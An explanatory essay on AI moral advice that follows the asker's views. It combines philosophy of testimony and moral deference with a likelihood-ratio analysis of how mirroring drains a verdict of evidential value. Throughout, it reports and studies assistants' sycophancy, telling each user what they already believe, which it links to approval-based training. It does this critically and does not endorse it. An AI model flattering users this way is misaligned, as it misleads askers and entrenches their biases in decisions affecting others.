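# AI moral verdicts that follow the asker's views, and why they lose their value as evidence

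## What it means to treat an AI as a moral authority

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer moral questions about as readily as factual ones, and some users believe an answer because the assistant gave it. Whether that is a good reason depends on what produced the answer. The language models behind these assistants (programs trained on very large amounts of text) have a known tendency to agree with the user. An answer that merely follows the user's opinion doesn't help the user find out whether that opinion is correct. The problem belongs partly to epistemology, the philosophical study of what makes a belief reasonable, and partly to the study of how AI systems behave.

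### Two siblings and a care home

A sister and a brother disagree about whether to move their mother into a care home. She is 84, has early dementia, fell twice last winter and has told them several times that she wants to stay in her own house. The sister thinks they ought to move her now, because the next fall could kill her. The brother thinks the move would be wrong while their mother can still say what she wants. Separately, they give the same AI assistant the same facts, add their own opinions and ask whether they are right. The sister reads that moving her mother is right because safety has to come first, while the brother reads that it would be wrong because her wishes deserve respect.

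Each sibling has received a moral verdict, a statement that a particular action or practice is right, wrong or permissible. The two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one is false. The other may well be true, but neither sibling can tell from their own screen which of them received it. The only difference between the two evenings was the view of the asker, the person who puts a moral question to the AI and who may already hold a view on it. Audience dependence means that the verdict varies with the asker's moral views while the facts of the case stay the same.

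Real siblings would describe the situation differently. She would dwell on the falls and he on what their mother said at Christmas, and different descriptions can properly get different answers. In ordinary use, the asker's choice of facts and the asker's view probably both affect the answer. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, found that in relationship questions the model often agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. The siblings' case keeps the facts the same to isolate the effect of the asker's view.

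Suppose the sister forwards the assistant's answer to her brother to support the move. She is giving him moral testimony, which is someone's say-so on a moral question, offered as a reason for belief. If he gives way because he trusts the assistant, without seeing for himself why the move is right, he is showing moral deference. He might instead find a point in the answer that he had missed, such as that their mother will settle more easily while she can still learn her way around a new building. If that point convinces him, he is not deferring to anyone, because it would be just as convincing from any other source.

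A moral authority, as the term is used here, is a source whose verdicts about right and wrong give others good reason to believe them, beyond the reasons they already had. This is different from having the right to command. A court with power over the mother's care could order the move, and the siblings would have to comply even if they thought the judge was mistaken. They could also agree to abide by the assistant's answer, as people abide by a coin toss, but they would first have to agree on which of them asks, because the answer follows the asker's views.

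### The argument

The case against the assistant's authority runs as follows.

1. A source has moral authority for an asker only if its verdict is evidence for that asker: learning the verdict must give the asker a reason for belief that he or she did not have before.
2. A verdict is evidence for a moral claim only if the source is likelier to give it when the claim is true than when the claim is false.
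3. If the asker's own view fixes the verdict, the source is just as likely to give that asker the verdict when the claim is false as when it is true.
4. So the verdict is no evidence for that asker, and on that question the source has no moral authority for him or her.

The standard way to compare the true case with the false case is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A family doctor might back the move eight times in ten if it were right and two times in ten if it were wrong. The ratio would be 4, which makes the doctor's backing decent evidence. Once the assistant has the sister's view, it backs the move every time in either case, so its ratio is 1 and its backing is no evidence. An assistant that follows the asker only some of the time falls in between, so its verdict is still some evidence,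 and one can calculate how much.

The probabilities describe how a source behaves over many similar cases, in some of which the move is right and in others wrong. They don't imply that the rightness of the move is a matter of chance. The argument assumes that one of the siblings could be mistaken, but the siblings also assume this when they argue about whether the move is right.

The words "for that asker" matter because the same verdict can still be evidence for someone else. If the sister is a good judge, the verdicts she gets back will be true more often than not, and a cousin who saw only the assistant's answer could learn from it what the sister thinks. The sister already knows her own view, so the verdict adds nothing to it, and if reading it makes her more confident, she has counted her own opinion twice.

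Audience dependence is also narrower than inconsistency. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early study of the chatbot, treats it as uncontroversial that a reliable moral adviser must give the same advice on the same issue. An assistant that picked its verdicts at random would fail this requirement even though it followed nobody's opinion. An assistant could also meet the requirement by recommending a care home to every family, whatever the facts, but its recommendation would be worthless as evidence. The argument requires a verdict that depends on the features of the case that make the action right or wrong.

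### How people use and rate AI moral advice

The argument matters little in practice unless some people take an AI's word on moral questions, and many people at least ask. Anthropic started with a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and classed roughly 6% of these as requests for personal guidance, meaning questions about what the user should do in their own life. Ethics was one of the nine subject categories and not among the four largest, but few moral questions are explicitly presented as ethical ones. The siblings' question would probably have been classed under relationships or health.

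Surveys point the same way, though their figures depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet use AI for emotional or social purposes. Elon University's summary of the same poll, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, says that 53% of this group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. That is about one online adult in seven. Pew Research Center (2026) asked only about emotional support and found that one US adult in ten used AI for it.

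In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain and found that 31% of those who use a chatbot at least weekly use it for personal and emotional support, which included help with important decisions. All respondents, including those who didn't use chatbots, were also asked how much they trusted chatbots on two subjects picked at random from six. Among those asked about personal relationships, 38% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 63% to 70% for subjects such as health and law. The sample came from an online panel in which 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, so the figure for weekly users is probably more representative than any figure for the whole population.

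People can ask an AI for moral advice without believing what it says. In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Danica Dillion and three colleagues studied whether people see moral expertise in what a model writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the two experiments from the preprint. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people, and found the model's slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. In the other, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and as equally nuanced.

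There are several reasons to discount this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a quick judgement by online raters is no reason to think Appiah's long-considered answer is worse. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which could account for part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier study comparing GPT-4 with undergraduates, attributes that study's result mainly to style. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

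Meincke and colleagues avoided that last problem by using 20 Ethicist dilemmas published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also used better-qualified raters: 17 academics and clergy, along with business students and people recruited online. Usefulness ratings for the model and for Appiah did not differ detectably. When raters had to choose between the two without knowing the source, they chose the model's advice 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

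Their main experiment, with 642 people, comes closer to testing deference. Participants who saw only the dilemma were asked whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, and they chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. Participants who read both pieces of advice were asked instead which was more useful. They chose the AI's advice in 46.8% of cases when the sources were labelled and 53.7% when they were not. The researchers acknowledge that the change of question may explain some of the rise. The 27.4% is the figure that bears on authority, because those participants had no reasoning to read and could judge only by the source, and most preferred a person. The higher figures show that people liked a text they had read, which they could do without deferring to its source.

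Neither team varied what the person with the dilemma believed. Each dilemma came from one letter-writer, and strangers with no stake in it judged the reply. A model could get all of these ratings and still tell each sibling what he or she already believes.

Two experiments give more direct evidence that agreement from an AI changes what askers believe. Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues ran them with more than 2,400 participants in total, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Some participants read accounts of quarrels along with an AI's response and imagined themselves as the person in the story, while others discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants whose AI agreed with them came away more convinced that they were in the right and less inclined to apologise than those whose AI did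 not flatter them.

People also look at the reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. So an asker who accepts a verdict is probably partly deferring to the assistant and partly weighing its arguments, in proportions that these studies do not separate. The argument in premises applies to the deferring. An argument that the asker has weighed can support the verdict without relying on the assistant's authority, though an assistant that follows the asker's view will tend to supply arguments for only one side.

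### Why training on approval can produce agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. One likely cause is a common training step in which developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that side with them, this step trains the model to side with users. Raters can check an arithmetic answer and mark down a pleasing mistake, but they can judge an answer about the siblings' mother only by their own moral opinions.

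Participants in Cheng's experiments had the preference that this explanation requires. They liked the agreeing models better, even when the advice was bad, and were more likely to say they would come back. The experiments support only the half of the explanation about what people like, because they did not follow a model through training. Anthropic similarly guesses that training its own model for helpfulness and empathy makes it hard for the model to stay neutral when a user has told one side of a story and then pushes back. The company wrote new training examples to discourage siding with the user and reported less of it in its next models, but could not say how much of the change was due to those examples. Measured rates vary a good deal by model and subject, and most are too low to say that the asker's view determines every verdict.

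### Three replies

Someone who wants to keep a role for AI in moral questions can answer the argument in three ways. The first is for the developer to publish a specification, a written statement of how its model should behave, and train the model to judge by it whoever is asking. The second is to hold that a model deserves trust if its verdicts are consistent across its users as a whole, even where an individual answer shifts toward the asker's views. The third is for the assistant to advise instead of judge. It would explain to the siblings the risks of another fall, what their mother stands to lose by moving, and the options in between, and leave the verdict to them.

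## What has to be true before a moral verdict is taken on trust

The siblings learned most of what they know about their mother's condition from other people. A doctor diagnosed the dementia, and a neighbour told them about one of the falls. Neither sibling checked, and hardly anyone would call that careless. So relying on an assistant's word is not odd in itself, but the doctor and the neighbour meet conditions that an audience-dependent assistant may not. Philosophers disagree about what those conditions are, and about whether meeting them is enough on moral questions, where many think people should make up their own minds.

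### Believing what one is told

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, philosophers divide mainly into reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Some require reasons to trust people's reports in general, while others require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Critics find the requirement too strict, because three-year-olds learn from parents whose reliability they have had no chance to check, and a traveller can learn the way to a hotel from a stranger.

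Non-reductionists, also called anti-reductionists, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless the hearer has a reason for doubt, which philosophers call a defeater. Critics find this too lax. In Jennifer Lackey's example, someone sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the report or to believe it. Lackey's own hybrid theory requires weaker positive reasons from the hearer and also requires that the speaker actually be reliable.

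If an assistant always follows the asker's view, and the asker knows this, none of these theories lets her rely on its verdict. A reductionist would ask the sister what reason she has to think the assistant is right about care homes after she has told it her opinion. Its accuracy about history or tax would not be a good enough reason, because a source can be reliable on one subject and not another. A non-reductionist would presume in the assistant's favour, but the sister's knowledge that it follows her view would defeat that presumption. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. The assistant is like that speaker, because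 its verdict would be the same whatever the facts about the mother were.

An asker who has never heard of sycophancy has no such defeater. Her case resembles a pair of examples by Sanford Goldberg in which Fred, who is normally reliable, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first example Fred knows this, and in the second he is making it up but it happens to be true. Wilma has the same grounds for belief both times, but Goldberg argues that she gains knowledge only in the first, because whether she gains it also depends on how Fred came to say it. On this view, the sister could be right about the move, and blameless in believing the assistant, without having learned from it that the move is right.

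It is also unclear whether a presumption of trust should cover AI. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended the presumption by arguing that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth. Developers train AI assistants partly on users' approval, so a non-reductionist would need another argument for trusting assistants by default.

### Doing better by following someone else

A source needs more than the absence of a reason for doubt to have moral authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of authority, the service conception, on which an authority exists to help people act on reasons that already apply to them. People should normally accept its directives only if they will comply with those reasons better by doing so than by deciding alone. The directives should also rest on those reasons. Raz was writing about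 practical authority, such as that of law. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On Zagzebski's account, a source has authority for an asker who conscientiously judges that believing the source is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone.

Suppose that on questions like this one the sister is right seven times in ten and the family doctor nine times in ten. Each answers yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they would both be right in 63, both be wrong in 3 and disagree in 34, and the doctor would be right in 27 of the disagreements. If the sister always followed the doctor, she would be right in 90 cases. If she overruled the doctor in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right in only 80. If she followed an assistant that always repeats her view, she would still be right in 70. The assistant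 fails Raz's first requirement because it never improves on her judgement. It fails the second because its verdict rests on her opinion, which is not a reason for or against moving her mother.

The comparison between 90 and 80 is the core of the track-record argument. Zagzebski and others use it to argue that an authority's word should replace the hearer's own reasons. Their opponents hold a total-evidence view, in which the authority's word is a strong reason to add to the hearer's own. Lackey objects to this replacement by describing an otherwise reliable pastor who tells a parishioner that women are inherently inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaced the parishioner's own reasons, the parishioner would have no basis for rejecting it.

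In the doctor's case, the sister should take the doctor's side on both views when they disagree, but the two views differ over how confident she should be. If the doctor's word replaces her own judgement, she should be 90% confident every time. If she combines the two judgements, she should be about 95% confident when they agree (63 cases out of 66) and 79% when they don't (27 out of 34). The combined figures are better because they use more information, which favours the total-evidence view. But agreement raises her confidence to 95% only because the doctor did not get the answer from her. If an assistant just repeats her view, she should remain at 70%.

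Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends the total-evidence view for AI systems. Lange accepts that some systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but he thinks the standard objections to replacement become more serious with AI. Users often can't see how a system reached its output, and its good record may lead them to assume it has already considered everything they know. A physician who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features mattered gives up medical reasons without getting new ones.

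Lange's rule tells users to withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. This last step makes the rule look more like replacement with exceptions than a weighing of all the evidence, although Lange presents it as a weighing.

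Audience dependence is a systematic bias, so under the rule, the sister should withhold deference once she knows about it. If she doesn't know, the last two exceptions may not help her. The verdict that conflicts with hers is on her brother's screen, where she may not see it. When a user has reasons that the system may have missed, Lange suggests, among other things, giving them to the system and asking for a new assessment. With a sycophantic assistant this could make matters worse, because the sister's reasons also reveal which answer she favours. Lange thinks that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. The nearest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

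### Whether moral questions are different

These theories treat the siblings' question much like a diagnosis. Two papers by the philosopher Sarah McGrath, *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) and *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), explain why that may be a mistake. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a reply to the second paper, illustrates the problem with two cases. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because Sarah, who knows geography, told him so. John believes that eating meat is permissible only because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so. Luc's belief seems sensible, but John's seems suspicious. This difference is awkward for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, some people are presumably better at finding them, and relying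 on those people should be no stranger than relying on a geographer.

The puzzle is about pure moral deference, in which the person deferring is as well informed and clear-headed as the person they defer to. John can ask Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar without raising suspicion, because that is a factual question. He can also ask her to suggest a grade for a student who has disrupted his class all semester, because he worries that his frustration will make him too harsh. The reply to McGrath concludes that pure moral deference looks suspicious because it is deference to an equal, which would be suspicious on other subjects too. If so, the suspicion is compatible with moral realism. This conclusion also suggests that an asker needs some reason to think the source is better placed to judge than they are.

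The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* call people pessimists if they find something wrong with relying on others' moral say-so, and optimists if they don't. In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) surveys the debate and defends a pessimist position. She finds the arguments that testimony can't pass on moral knowledge unconvincing, but thinks it usually can't pass on moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, including in similar but not identical cases. If the brother understands why it would be wrong to move their mother while she can still say what she wants, he can also work out what changes when she no longer can. If he only has the assistant's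 word for it, he may not know what to think when her condition gets worse.

Understanding also matters to Hills because it is connected with acting well. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but in her view his action lacks moral worth because he did not act for the reasons that make it right. Hills concedes that most people are not fully virtuous and may judge badly if left to themselves. She thinks some people should practise making their own moral judgements, perhaps with advice, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable.

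Robert Howell's objection concerns character. In his 2014 paper *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, he imagines looking up moral answers the way we look up facts. He accepts that a person can gain moral knowledge from testimony and act rightly on it. But virtue requires beliefs, feelings and motives that fit together, and a belief taken on someone's word may come without the matching feelings or motives. The person may also be unable to connect it with their other moral beliefs. Hills replies that moral beliefs formed by intuition can be isolated in the same way. A person could even start by trusting a reliable source and develop the feelings and connections later.

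Paulina Sliwa, an optimist about moral testimony, argues that suspicion of it has ordinary explanations. Some of the standard examples involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, and their ignorance is what troubles us. Others concern disputed questions such as eating meat, where nobody should expect to find a reliable source. In still others, the person asking seems to be avoiding responsibility. Sliwa holds that without these features there is nothing wrong with trusting moral testimony. Hills doubts that this explains everything. People who decline to defer often think it is important to consider the matter themselves. Doubts about other people's reliability don't explain this, since the same doubts apply to their own judgement.

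David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) appeals to risk. If someone else is more likely to be right about whether an action would wrong a third person, refusing to defer makes it more likely that the third person will be wronged. In the siblings' case, their mother bears that risk. It would be hard to justify a lower chance of treating her rightly just so that her children understand the decision better. A pessimist can answer that understanding also helps people decide well in later cases. The more serious limitation is that Enoch's argument applies only once the asker has found a source that is more likely to be right.

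In Karen Jones's example, Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it except in blatant cases. The women he knows call certain men sexist for reasons he can't see, and Jones argues that he should take their word for it. The women can help Peter because they don't share his blind spot. Stephanie can help John with the grade for a similar reason, since the student hasn't annoyed her. If the women had called a man sexist only when Peter already thought so, or if Stephanie had suggested the grade John already had in mind, asking them would have been pointless. The case for deferring is strongest when the asker's own judgement is biased or tired, but a source that repeats that judgement also repeats the bias.

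### If moral deference is always wrong

A strict pessimist thinks people should never believe a moral claim on someone's say-so, and might conclude that audience dependence does no harm, since people lose nothing they were entitled to use when an assistant's say-so is worthless. Hills does not go this far, and the Peter case suggests that few people should. But even if the strict pessimist is right, a verdict has another use.

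A verdict can be a reason to think again. The brother might refuse on principle to believe the move is right just because the doctor says so, but he can still take the doctor's disagreement as a sign that he has overlooked something and go back over the case. If he then changes his mind, it is for reasons he understands. Hills allows for this, since on her account a virtuous person is willing to take advice and talk problems through. In the earlier example, the doctor's disagreement raises the chance that the sister is wrong from 30% to 79%, which gives her a strong reason to reconsider even if she is unwilling to defer.

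This use also requires independence. An assistant that always agrees never prompts anyone to reconsider, and its agreement can make people surer of themselves, as it did in Myra Cheng's experiments. An assistant that always disagreed might make people think harder, as a devil's advocate does, but it would disagree just as often when they were right as when they were wrong. Disagreement is evidence of a mistake only if the source disagrees more often when the asker is mistaken.

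So pessimists and optimists would use a moral source differently, but both have reason to want one whose judgement does not come from the asker and is good enough to be worth consulting.

### How to recognise a good moral judge

It is hard to find out whether a source's moral judgement is good because, as McGrath argues, there is no agreed, independent check on who usually gets moral questions right. Hills notes that nobody accredits moral experts, and that widespread disagreement about ethics should lower confidence in every candidate. She adds that the asker only needs someone with the experience and good judgement to be right about the question at hand, not about everything. Such a person is easier to identify among people the asker knows. The siblings may know an aunt who moved her own husband into a care home and has thought honestly about it since, but they know much less about how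 an assistant arrives at its answers.

Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

He thinks track records may be the best of these. A novice can check them because a claim that only an expert can assess at one time may be one that anyone can assess later. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A patient who knows no medicine can notice that a treatment worked. Moral verdicts can seldom be checked this way. If the mother moves and is content, or stays at home and falls, the siblings will learn whether certain predictions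 were correct, but they could still disagree about whether the decision was right, given what they knew and what she wanted.

The siblings have some partial substitutes. They can check an assistant's factual claims, such as how long people with early dementia usually take to settle in a new place. They can also check whether it gets easy moral questions right, but almost any source would, so passing is little evidence that it gets hard ones right. Or they could compare its past verdicts with what they themselves came to think later. That comparison is only as reliable as their later judgement, and they were asking because they doubted their judgement.

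Without track records, credentials are also worth less. On Goldman's account, novices can trust qualifications partly because experts with verified records train and certify others. Nobody has established an initial group of such experts in ethics. A model's closest equivalent to a credential is a score on a test of moral competence, but people had to decide which answers counted as correct.

Agreement from other sources helps only if they didn't all get their opinion from the same place. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. He proves more generally that a source adds nothing if it is as likely to follow another's opinion when that opinion is false as when it is true. If the sister tells three assistants what she thinks and all three agree with her, their agreement may only repeat her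 opinion. Even if she doesn't tell them her view, the three verdicts may not be independent, since developers train their models on overlapping text and by similar methods. Goldman notes that experts in one field often share influences too.

Arguments are easier to assess in ethics than in most expert fields. Goldman's novices struggle because experts rely on premises that outsiders can't check, but the siblings can follow most of what anyone could say about their mother's safety and wishes. They should still be careful about inferring good judgement from a good performance. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies can reflect coaching instead of knowledge, and language models write fluently on either side of a question. He also pictures two experts answering each other's points, whereas the sister is using one assistant that already has her side of the dispute.

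As for interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who can't evaluate the research can still take the sponsor into account. Lange suggests that AI systems have an advantage here because they operate without social or economic pressure, which may be true of a system that reads X-rays but is doubtful for a chat assistant. The assistant has no money at stake in the mother's move, but its developer benefits when users come back, and training on approval can turn that interest into a tendency to agree. This bias favours whichever answer the asker already prefers, so unlike the drug companies' bias, it doesn't consistently favour one conclusion.

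Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and does not know who committed it. The juror can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. The sister can likewise find out whether the assistant's verdict depends on hers without first settling whether the move is right. She can start a new conversation and present the same facts while posing as someone who opposes the move. If the verdict changes with the stated view, she has good reason to give it less weight. If it stays the same, the assistant has passed one of the few checks available to her, but it could still be giving everyone the same wrong answer.

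## How much a verdict is worth when the judge follows the asker

Goldman's proof about followers covers an assistant that always sides with the asker. A small extension gives numbers for assistants that do so only some of the time.

### The guru and his followers

Goldman argued that an extra person who agrees with an opinion doesn't always add weight to it, even if that person is reliable. His counterexample is a guru whose followers copy all his opinions. In a 1981 model by Lehrer and Wagner, anyone whose opinion seems better than a random guess sways a novice some way towards it. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, so on this model each of them should sway the novice about as much as he does. Rumours raise the same problem, since hearing a story from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same place.

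The proof compares two likelihood ratios. Call the claim H, the guru X and one follower Y. If a novice learns only that X believes H, the ratio is

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

If the novice learns that both believe it, the ratio is

P(X and Y believe H, if H is true) ÷ P(X and Y believe H, if H is false).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The ratio for two believers therefore equals the ratio for X alone multiplied by

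P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

This last factor contains everything Y adds. A blind follower believes H whenever the guru does, so both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1. If the guru believes H in 80% of cases where H is true and 20% of cases where it is false, his opinion has a ratio of 4, and adding the follower's opinion leaves the ratio at 4. A novice who mistook the follower for a second independent expert would multiply 4 by 4 and get 16.

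This holds even if the follower isn't blind. Goldman calls Y a non-discriminating reflector of X if Y is just as likely to follow X's opinion when it is false as when it is true. If Y follows X 80% of the time in both cases, the factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and if Y follows X 40% of the time, it is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is also 1. If Y dissents 20% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's dissent is worthless as evidence too.

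The sister is in the guru's position, and the assistant is her follower. Her 60% or 70% confidence already accounts for how reliable her own judgement is, so the assistant's verdict can help her only through the last factor. If the assistant always repeats her view, that factor is 1, however good her judgement is.

Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the opinion independently of X, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or Y may hear X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, find that the objections fail, and then agree. The second way matters for AI because people usually tell an assistant what they think. The sister can reveal her view and still get useful agreement, as long as the assistant would have rejected a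 bad case for the move.

She needs some reason to believe that it would have. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts' opinions as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary, and count the experts on each side. But researchers have repeatedly found AI assistants agreeing with users, which is evidence that their opinions aren't independent. Goldman in any case thinks a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. The opinion of one aunt who made up her own mind about the care home may be better evidence than the verdicts of ten assistants that were given the sister's opinion first.

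### When the judge follows the asker only sometimes

An assistant's independent judgement is the verdict it would give if it didn't know the asker's view. Its accuracy, a, is the share of cases in which that judgement is right. Its mirroring rate, s, is the share of cases in which it repeats the asker's view instead of giving its independent judgement. Suppose that a is 0.8 and that the sister is 60% confident that her mother should move.

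In 100 cases like hers, the askers would be right in 60 and wrong in 40 if their confidence is realistic. The assistant in this example mirrors the asker's view half the time.

In the 60 cases where the asker is right, the assistant mirrors the asker 30 times and judges independently the other 30 times, getting 24 right. So it agrees with the asker 54 times and disagrees 6 times. In the 40 cases where the asker is wrong, it mirrors the asker 20 times and judges independently the other 20 times, getting 16 right. So it agrees 24 times and disagrees 16 times.

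In total, the assistant agrees with the asker 78 times, and the asker is right in 54 of those cases (69%). It disagrees 22 times, and the asker is right in 6 of those (27%). Agreement raises the sister's confidence a little, from 60% to 69%, while disagreement lowers it much more, to 27%.

The general formulas come from the same reasoning. When the assistant agrees, the likelihood ratio in favour of the asker's view is

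[s + (1 − s)a] ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − a)].

When it disagrees, the ratio against the asker's view is

(1 − s)a ÷ (1 − s)(1 − a) = a ÷ (1 − a).

To use a ratio, the sister converts her confidence to odds, multiplies them by the ratio for agreement or divides them by the ratio for disagreement, and converts the result back. A confidence of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the ratio for agreement is 1.5, agreement raises those odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the ratio for disagreement is 4, disagreement lowers the original odds to 0.375 to 1, or 27%. The results for four mirroring rates follow.

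| Mirroring rate (s) | Ratio for agreement | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement | How often it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 86% | 27% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 27% | 22% |
| 0.9 | about 1.07 | 62% | 27% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | never arises | 0% |

Following the asker destroys a verdict's value as evidence completely only when the assistant does it every time. Below that rate, agreement is still some evidence, but it weakens quickly as the assistant follows more often. If the assistant mirrors the asker's view one time in ten, the likelihood ratio for agreement drops from 4 to about 2.9.

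Better moral judgement does little to fix this. If the assistant's independent judgement were never wrong, the ratio for agreement would be 1 ÷ s, which is 2 for an assistant that mirrors the asker half the time and about 1.1 for one that mirrors nine times in ten. Agreement from the second assistant would still be very weak evidence, because askers could not tell when it was using its own judgement.

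Disagreement keeps its full ratio of 4 at every mirroring rate below 1, because the factor (1 − s) appears in both halves of the formula and cancels. An assistant that is mirroring never disagrees, so any disagreement must come from its independent judgement. This is why people take notice when a friend who praises everything tells them not to send a letter. The friend's objection counts as much as one from anyone else with the same judgement, but it comes less often.

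The sister's confidence after the reply, averaged over the possible replies according to how likely each is, must equal the 60% she started with. Otherwise she could predict how the reply would change her mind and should have changed it already. If the assistant mirrors her half the time, there is a 78% chance that it agrees and her confidence rises to 69%, and a 22% chance that it disagrees and her confidence falls to 27%, which averages to 60%. So before reading the reply, she can ask herself how likely the assistant is to tell her she is wrong. If she can't imagine it doing so, its agreement should not reassure her.

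The assistant can improve her decision only by disagreeing, since agreement leaves her doing what she would have done anyway. Suppose that in the 100 cases she acts on her own view unless the assistant disagrees. With an assistant that mirrors half the time, she changes course 22 times, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse, and is right in 70 cases instead of 60. She would be right in 80 with an assistant that never mirrors and in 62 with one that mirrors nine times in ten. If she started out 90% confident, disagreement would lower her confidence only to 69%. She would probably still go ahead with the move, but she would have good reason to check first.

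An asker can't tell how much a verdict is worth only from how often the assistant agrees. The assistant that mirrors half the time agrees in 78% of the cases above. Another assistant could also agree 78% of the time, but equally often whether the asker is right or wrong, and its verdicts wouldn't be evidence either way. To tell the two apart, askers with opposite views have to put the same case to the model.

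### Where the formulas can mislead

The formulas assume that an assistant is as likely to mirror a false view as a true one. That could be wrong in either direction. An assistant might mirror well-argued views more often, and those views might be more likely to be true. Suppose it mirrors 90% of the time when the asker is right and 50% when she is wrong. It then agrees with 98% of true views and 60% of false ones, so agreement has a ratio of about 1.6. Disagreement has a ratio of 20, because the assistant disagrees with 40% of false views and only 2% of true ones.

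But people with a weak case may also push harder, especially when they feel accused in a quarrel. If the assistant mirrors 90% of the time when the asker is wrong and 50% when she is right, it agrees with 92% of false views and 90% of true ones. Its agreement is then very slight evidence that she is wrong, and its disagreement is slight evidence that she is right. This reversal requires a large difference between the two mirroring rates, but it shows that the special value of disagreement depends on when the assistant mirrors as well as how often.

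Another assumption is that the assistant's independent mistakes are unrelated to the asker's. Assistants learn from text by people who share many of their users' moral assumptions, so some overlap is likely. If the assistant, judging independently, disagrees with only six in ten of the sister's mistaken views and agrees with eight in ten of her correct ones, its agreement has a ratio of 2 before any mirroring. Its disagreement has a ratio of 3.

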